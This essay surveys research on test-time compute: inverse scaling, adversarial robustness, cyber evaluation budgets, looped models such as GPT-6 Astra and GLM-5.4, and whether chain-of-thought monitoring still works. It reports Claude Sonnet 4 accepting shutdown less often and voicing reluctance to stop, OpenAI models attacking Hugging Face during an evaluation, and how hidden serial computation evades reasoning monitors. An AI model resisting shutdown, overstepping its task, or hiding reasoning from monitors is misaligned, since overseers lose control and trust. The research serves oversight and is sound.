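Comparing several runs on the same question removes that problem, but some runs still start better than others. Suppose a model finds the right approach at once in half of its runs. These runs end after 1,000 tokens, and 90% are correct. In the other half, it starts badly, backtracks, and finishes after 4,000 tokens, and 50% are correct. The long runs are less accurate, but if they had been stopped at 1,000 tokens, perhaps only 10% would have been correct. In that case, the additional 3,000 tokens raised their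 accuracy by 40 percentage points.

Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers to the AIME problems until every one was below a set length, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the limit. In one problem they inspected, the short run went straight to the right approach, while the longer one backtracked repeatedly. They suggest that short runs tend to be those that were on track from the start. Forcing the same model to keep reasoning, however, had raised its accuracy.

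An experimenter therefore has to impose the length of reasoning to find out what longer reasoning does. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models under two conditions. In one, they set an effort level or token budget and added prompts such as "think harder". In the other, they left the length to the models, sampled five responses per question, and compared the shortest with the second shortest and so on. Imposing the length is the better test, but the budgets were requests that changed the actual length only modestly, and a prompt to think harder may itself suggest that the question is difficult.

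### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

Gema and colleagues built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to hurt performance, an effect they call inverse scaling. The table gives the results for three of the models: Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

| Task | Length imposed | Length chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 is stable; R1 shows no comparable fall | Opus 4 falls similarly; o3 falls slightly; R1 falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
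| Counting, with irrelevant Python code | Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improves; R1 is stable | Opus 4 falls less; o3 is mixed; R1 is stable |
| Predicting grades, no examples given | Opus 4 gets worse; R1 partly does; o3 is noisy | Mostly flat or noisy |
| Logic grid puzzles | Opus 4 rises, falls and recovers; o3 is mostly noisy; R1 falls, but within the noise | All three fall, R1 the most |

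The counting questions are trivial, and the answer is always two. A typical one mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five sentences about probability or snippets of code, and asks how many fruits you have. The models' reasoning dwelt on the irrelevant details, turned to the simple answer, and then often returned to the details. Opus 4 gives the clearest evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, since its accuracy fell even when the experimenters set the budget. R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% only when the experimenters did not set the length, so the selection effect may explain much of that drop.

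A variant imitated famous puzzles. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the Birthday Paradox and applied its solution instead of answering "one". Under imposed budgets, adding distractors tended to improve accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

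In the third task, the models predicted students' grades from details of their daily lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which seem plausible but predict grades less well. Giving it examples of 8 or 16 students with known grades largely corrected this.

In the grid puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out facts such as who lives where. Gema and colleagues conclude from the stronger decline in the right-hand column that models allocate their own reasoning badly. The selection effect explains the same pattern at least as well, because a run that reaches a contradiction goes on longer and is more likely to fail. Gema and colleagues' reading of the transcripts fits this explanation, since the shortest answers went through the clues in order, while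 the longest went through every arrangement and included doubts about each deduction.

The models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests. The results therefore show that longer reasoning can do harm, but give little evidence of how often it does so in normal use.

### Answers about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes relevant to safety. One set is about being shut down, for example a plan to unplug the model and replace it with a better assistant. As its reasoning got longer, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepts shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The rate rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71% to 72% for R1.

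Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question by denying any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting and helping, but expressed uncertainty about whether this preference was real or simulated.

These are answers to a questionnaire, not attempts to avoid shutdown. The researchers also chose this set because its trends were clear, while most of the other sets gave flat or noisy results. With 15 sets and nine models, a few trends could arise by chance. Still, Sonnet 4 would have appeared noticeably more compliant in a safety test with reasoning switched off than in one that allowed long reasoning. Ouro's rate of harmful responses similarly depended on how many passes it made.

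### Losing a right answer in newer models

Gema and colleagues tested no models newer than May 2025. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on later models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 very large token budgets on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. A model could submit up to 999 answers per task. In one condition, the only feedback was that its answer had been saved.

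The main results score each run at every point by its best submission so far, so the curve can never fall, even if later answers are worse. Choosing a maze network's best iteration by checking each one against the correct solutions has the same flaw.

In a footnote, McFadyen and colleagues report that solve rates fell on most of the tests when they scored only the first or the last submission, as a real user would have to. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, the models kept their correct answers. This may be because code can be run to check it, while models have no comparable way to check a medical answer.

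Each model call had the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, so a larger total budget mostly meant more steps and attempts rather than longer uninterrupted reasoning. The experiment therefore isn't a replication of the inverse-scaling results.

### Does more reasoning resist attacks?

Longer reasoning might also make models harder to manipulate. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long the models reasoned. With more reasoning, many kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate tended to zero. The researchers had not trained the models on examples of attacks for these tasks. They acknowledge important exceptions, and settings where more reasoning did not make the models more reliable.

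Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, used budget forcing and found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But they dispute how general the benefit is, because they also found that more reasoning consistently makes a model less robust if the intermediate reasoning is accessible.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different goals an attacker may have. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a manipulation before it answers, but it also produces more text in which something harmful or secret might appear. If every reasoning token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a secret, 1,000 tokens would reveal it 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 15% of the time, even if the final answer never did. So the benefit depends on whether outsiders can see the reasoning.

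The benefit of longer reasoning also seems to depend on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that additional computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust. Its hypothesis is that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, developers can't replace training against attacks with longer reasoning, because that training makes the reasoning effective.

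Attackers can also write inputs that make a model compute for far longer than it needs to, which raises costs and delays the answer.

### Cyber tests at different budgets

When a developer or government tests what a model can do, the result depends partly on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and the security company Irregular tested this on hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the higher limits than older ones.

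The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion.

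The 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive because evaluators need many tasks and several repeats, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. AISI and Irregular also looked at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Stopping at the lowest point is sensible for someone who pays for many tasks, but a determined attacker might spend more on a single task.

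Longer tasks also need more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. On one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

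The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI measures how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Outside hacking, the value of a larger budget varies a lot. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budgets in common use with their own, averaging over the six models:

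| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

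The figure for FrontierMath comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets there were already large. But HealthBench scores rose almost not at all with over 600 times as many tokens, even with scoring that credits the best answer.

### More thinking or more attempts?

A model can use test-time compute for one long attempt or for several separate ones. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1/3 and three attempts, that probability is about 70%. Making several attempts helps only if someone can tell which one succeeded, as with the Sudoku check.

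Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results of both kinds. The benchmark consists of 68 open mathematical conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so a wrong proof can't pass as a right one. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or a different setup. Over all attempts, Astra solved five:

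| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The increase from two to five reflects more than longer thinking, and a pricing mistake described by Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős* helps to separate the causes. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. The failed attempts in the official run had actually cost $545 to $572. Problem 1 was solved in the same run for $405, but the researchers left it out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a limit of about $550, the single-attempt score would have been three.

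Astra failed to solve problem 548 in the official run after spending more than $545, but solved it in another attempt for $363. That success came from trying again or from a changed setup, not from a larger budget. Solving problem 571 cost $617, more than the official run allowed, but Astra also failed it in two of three attempts, so the success could have come from the larger budget or from one of these other causes.

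All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Astra still never solved 63 of the 68 conjectures, even though it attempted 56 of those 63 between two and five times. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved by anyone, many of them in a release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The 3% score was correct for one model under one set of limits, but it was a poor guide to what would be solved within weeks.

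### What a single budget can't rule out

If an evaluation counts a task as solved once any attempt succeeds, a larger budget cannot lower the score, so the score at one budget is a lower bound on the score at any larger budget. The measurement gives no upper bound, even when the score is zero, as the simulated network attack showed.

For behaviour such as refusing harmful requests or accepting shutdown, a result at one reasoning budget doesn't set an upper or lower limit on results at other budgets. With longer reasoning, Sonnet 4 became less accepting of shutdown and o3 became slightly more accepting. If a developer tests a model at medium effort but sells access to high effort, the tests don't cover the setting customers will use.

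Measuring at several budgets shows whether the result is still changing where the test ends. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope there from the score y at the largest budget and at half of it:

slope = (y(largest) − y(half)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in points for a tenfold increase in tokens. If the score rises from 40% to 43% over the last doubling, the slope is 3 / log10(2), or about 10 points. They treat a slope below 1 as a plateau. At the largest budget, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were above 1, so the models' limits had not been reached on either test.

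A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a single score, but it doesn't prove one. Opus 4's accuracy on the grid puzzles fell and then recovered with more reasoning, and Huginn's exam score stayed at chance before it rose. The test itself can also cause a plateau, for example through a cap on the number of steps or poor compaction.

The curve also needs a description of how the model could use the tokens and what feedback it received. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists the number of samples, reasoning steps, search depth, rounds of verification and tool calls as different parts of a compute budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they weren't. For a model that will work without such feedback, a curve for its last answer would be more useful than one for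 its best, because only the last-answer curve can reveal overthinking.

By AISI's estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete four in five hacking tasks of the length that an expert needs 16 minutes for. The estimate assumes AISI's own setup, a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each task, and tasks similar to those in the test. Because AISI states the token budget, anyone who plans to give the model 50 million tokens can tell that they need another measurement.

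## GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.4: repeated layers in widely used models

A token limit caps the number of tokens a model writes, but not the computation behind each one. A model that repeats its layers does more computation per token, none of which appears in the text. Most earlier looped language models were experimental. In the autumn of 2026, discussion of the design extended to two flagship products, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.4 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai itself announced that GLM-5.4 repeats layers, but most of the evidence about Astra is second-hand.

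### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the report.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the reporting was confused. His only technical detail was that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra repeats layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to the same statement.

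Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If that summary is accurate, Astra loops to some extent. But Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, still treated the report as unconfirmed after Astra's release. He thinks looping is highly likely, though he notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

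Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. His 6 September essay discusses monitoring at length but doesn't describe Astra's layers. In November, a paper on measuring depth still quoted his original sentence.

### What Z.ai has disclosed about GLM-5.4

Z.ai presented GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. The model has about 750 billion weights and runs 28 of its layers twice for every token. Z.ai had found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones given the same amount of computation, according to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026). The company therefore started with a finished model, GLM-5, and trained it further to adapt it to the second pass. In the company's own comparison on a model with 30 billion weights, this method noticeably improved results and raised the total cost of training by about 10%. The gains were largest in mathematics,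 scientific reasoning and tasks with long texts.

Other developers reached the opposite conclusion about training from scratch. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs 22 layers twice. Its developers found that training the looped design from the start worked better than converting a finished model. They also found that using more than two passes added little and made training slower and less stable.

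Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 performs like models with two to three trillion weights. It had not published full test results at launch, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. The second pass is unlikely to explain such a large gain by itself. In the small models of Schwethelm and colleagues, running a block twice worked about as well as having 1.4 different blocks, and GLM-5.4 repeats only some of its layers.

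Learned gates set how much the second pass changes each token's state, as DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari* explains. They resemble the learned step size in InfiLoop. The gates are not halting units, because the model computes both passes for every token, even when a gate leaves the state almost unchanged. To save memory, the second pass reuses most of the attention data from the first and creates new data only for a window of nearby tokens.

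The looping seems to have shortened the written reasoning a little, which leaves less for people to read. Inc. Russia reports that the model used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on several of Z.ai's tests, and that part of the computation moved from the text into the loops.

Z.ai also admits that GLM-5.4 sometimes reasons and rechecks its work for far too long. An early outside test found the same problem, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. On a benchmark called KingBench 4, GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. The saving of 10% to 14% is consistent with this, since a model can write less than it would have without loops and still write much more than a competitor. The fixed two passes through the layers don't determine when the written reasoning ends, so it needs its own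 stopping rule.

Z.ai is now studying adaptive depth, in which harder tasks would get more passes. It plans a much larger next model, with more weights and greater depth. The company has promised to release GLM-5.4's weights after it finishes its safety work, but has given no date.

### Opaque serial depth

Pachocki's statement depends on what "depth" means. Counting layers is unreliable because designers divide networks into layers in different ways. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

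They start from an argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and independent groups. An ordinary transformer can do a lot of work in parallel for each token, but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. To take more of these steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. People can read those results too, so monitors have a good chance of seeing the reasoning behind a difficult plan.

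To count those steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the model as a circuit of simple operations. An addition or multiplication takes two numbers and counts as one step. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest path counts. Consider a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
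- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds in the same way, without the function, for 3 more.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. It could be lower, since a more efficient circuit might compute the same result in fewer steps. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. Without the size limit, an enormous lookup table could replace a long computation with a short one.

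Some points in a language model's circuit are readable, such as the tokens the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's open Gemma 3 models: 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion weights. The length of the text has little effect on these bounds, and doubling it adds only 8 steps in the smallest model.

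It matters much more in a network that carries an unreadable state from each token to the next. A path can then run through the whole text inside the state, even if the network also writes a readable token at every position. With L layers, T tokens and states of D numbers, the bounds grow in proportion to

standard transformer: L × (log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

If the text becomes a thousand times as long, a standard transformer gains about ten steps in each layer that attends to all of it. A recurrent network can take nearly a thousand times as many steps as before, once the text has many more tokens than the network has layers.

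### Redwood Research's version

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this choice to whoever uses the measure, although they suggested two ways to make it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, set a fixed standard. Text counts as readable under three conditions:

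1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as prose or code.
2. Its developers have not since added outputs without a human meaning, such as vectors or invented tokens.
3. They have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Without the third condition, a developer could encode the model's internal state as ordinary words, pass the words to the next step, decode them, and claim that the reasoning was in text.

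This standard lets a company calculate the depth before training, from the design and the intended settings. But it doesn't account for how ordinary reinforcement learning changes the text. If a model's chain of thought turns into gibberish during such training, its tokens still count as readable, so a low depth doesn't guarantee reasoning that people can follow. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitoring.

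The measure can also make a model look more worrying than it is. In an earlier version, published in September, Redwood Research noted that the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth mainly because of operations that take many steps but very little computation. Redwood considers this a flaw in the definition.

### What a cap on iterations guarantees

Suppose a model has 100 layers, of which 50 run once and the other 50 run k times. Between one written token and the next, a computation can pass through

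50 + 50k layers

Redwood Research also gives a rough formula for the number of steps in each layer of a standard transformer. With states of 8,192 numbers and a text of a million tokens, the formula gives 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps.

| Times the block runs (k) | Layers between tokens | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8,900 |
| 2 | 150 | 13,350 |
| 4 | 250 | 22,250 |
| 32 | 1,650 | 146,850 |

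By Redwood Research's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. In this example, running the block twice would stay below that depth, and running it four times would exceed it. Repeating layers therefore doesn't necessarily make a model deeper than existing ones. A model that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as one with 120 separate layers.

Pachocki's statement implies a cap of this kind. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, but if it were 100 layers, a factor of two would allow 200, and the block in the example could run at most three times, far fewer than Huginn's 32 iterations. A factor of two still matters because depth has grown slowly in open models. Redwood Research estimates that doubling it through looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

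A convergence rule alone does not limit the number of iterations. Suppose a run ends when the state is a hundred times closer to its fixed point than when it started. If each iteration halves the distance, this takes seven iterations, and the example model's depth is 400 layers. If each iteration reduces the distance by only 1%, it takes 459 iterations, and the depth is 23,000 layers. A state in a limit cycle would never satisfy the rule. In practice, designers set a maximum number of iterations, which determines how much unread computation is possible.

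The average number of passes is a poor guide to this limit. If a model with adaptive depth runs the block 1.5 times per token on average but may run it eight times, its depth is 450 layers. The longest runs could fall on the hardest steps, where seeing the reasoning would be most useful to a monitor. For this reason, Redwood Research considers the maximum depth in use the most important figure to track. If Z.ai adopts adaptive depth, it would have to report the largest number of passes, because the typical number would understate the model's depth.

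### When one token can use another's later iterations

The formula 50 + 50k assumes that every unread path ends when the model writes a token. Critics of Pachocki's statement say this may be false for a looped model, depending on how it stores attention data.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer uses the keys and values that earlier tokens produced at the same layer. Information can move up through the layers or forward through the text, but it can't return to a lower layer without passing through a generated token. A looped model that stores separate keys and values for every iteration works the same way. But this takes a lot of memory, so some designs share keys and values between iterations.

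The Huginn paper describes one such scheme. Suppose the model runs ten iterations per token but can store data from only five. Iteration 6 then overwrites the data from iteration 1, iteration 7 overwrites the data from iteration 2, and so on. The next token's first iteration therefore uses data from the previous token's sixth iteration. It can continue that computation for about five more iterations and pass the result on in the same way. Over 1,000 tokens, the computation could run for about 5,000 iterations, although no token had more than ten, and the text written during that time could be about something else.

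Some looped models do have this property. Huginn's developers point out that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of iterations. Ouro also has it when it keeps only the last pass's data while generating text, because the first pass on each new token then uses results from the fourth pass on earlier tokens. GLM-5.4 does not appear to have it. According to DonanımHaber, its second pass reuses data from the first, so information still moves only upwards.

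Even when there is a path through the stored data, a model may not learn to use it. In ordinary training, such as Ouro's, an early iteration never sees another token's later iterations. A model trained only in this way would probably not learn to carry a long line of reasoning along such a path, though training on its own output could change that. OpenAI has not said how Astra stores this data, or whether Pachocki's figure applies to one token or to a whole response.

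The objection's author ran an informal test, giving models long lists of simple calculations on four variables, such as "b = b − d", and asking for the final value of one of them. The models had to answer with a single number, and the author checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. The list length at which Astra's success rate fell to 50% was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model and seven times that of GPT-4. A sevenfold difference is surprising if depth limits the number of calculations and Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

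The author then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing all the steps, for instance because some operations make certain final values much more likely than others. New versions of the test used operations without this weakness. Every model did worse on them, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

Even the improved test can't reveal Astra's design, because the number of steps a model can do without writing them down isn't simply proportional to its depth. A model that combined a list of swaps in pairs, the shortcut that looped transformers could in theory use for permutations, would need five rounds for 32 swaps and only eight for 256, so a little extra depth would be enough for a much longer list. A wider network or better training could also help a model use its layers more fully. The test does give good reason not to treat depth as a direct measure of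 what a model can do without writing.

### The dispute over monitoring

The first reactions to The Information's report were severe. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-authored Redwood Research's depth measure, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI would be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Both wrote before Pachocki gave his figure for depth.

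Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". He said companies could lose the ability to investigate incidents by reading models' chains of thought. When OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

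Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets. They feared that if a leading company makes looping normal, others might copy it and go further, until models do most of their reasoning where people can't see it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that others might take this step even if OpenAI didn't.

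Looping makes such a race easier in one respect, because a looped model can run its existing layers again, while adding a layer to an ordinary model requires training new weights. But extra passes don't always help. Ouro's accuracy fell after the fourth pass, Nanbeige's developers gained little beyond the second, and GLM-5.4 stops at two. Z.ai's plan to increase depth further is some evidence for Kokotajlo's concern, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI set the precedent, because Ouro and Nanbeige both appeared before anyone reported on Astra's design.

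Raschka disputes that looping implies hidden reasoning. A looped model still writes its chain of thought one token at a time, with more computation for each token. Kahn's explanation that a looped model writes only its final answer is therefore wrong as a general description. It fits a different design, in which a model feeds its internal state back to itself instead of writing tokens.

A looped model might still write less because it needs to record fewer intermediate steps. Raschka observes that Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same accuracy, but more capable models often do. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret for that reason. This is a good argument against treating short reasoning as a sign of looping, but it is less reassuring about monitoring,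 since a monitor has less text to read whatever the cause.

In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Nobody has shown publicly what caused that change. Raschka points out that OpenAI's results don't establish looping as the cause. Redwood Research also calls the cause unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

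*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three other reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, although it tries not to train the reasoning itself to look good. Second, models have become better at controlling their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. None of these reasons requires repeated layers, but the third is hard to separate from the critics' concern, because extra depth would also let a model do more before it has to write.

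The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo co-wrote the 2025 position paper with several OpenAI researchers, and TNW (2026) notes that they all agreed at the time on what should happen next. Pachocki also describes this kind of monitoring as fragile and wants to strengthen it.

Kokotajlo asked him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications, and Redwood Research wants companies to publish the depth of their models. For a looped model, a useful disclosure would include the maximum number of iterations any setting allows and whether a token's early iterations can use the results of another token's later ones.
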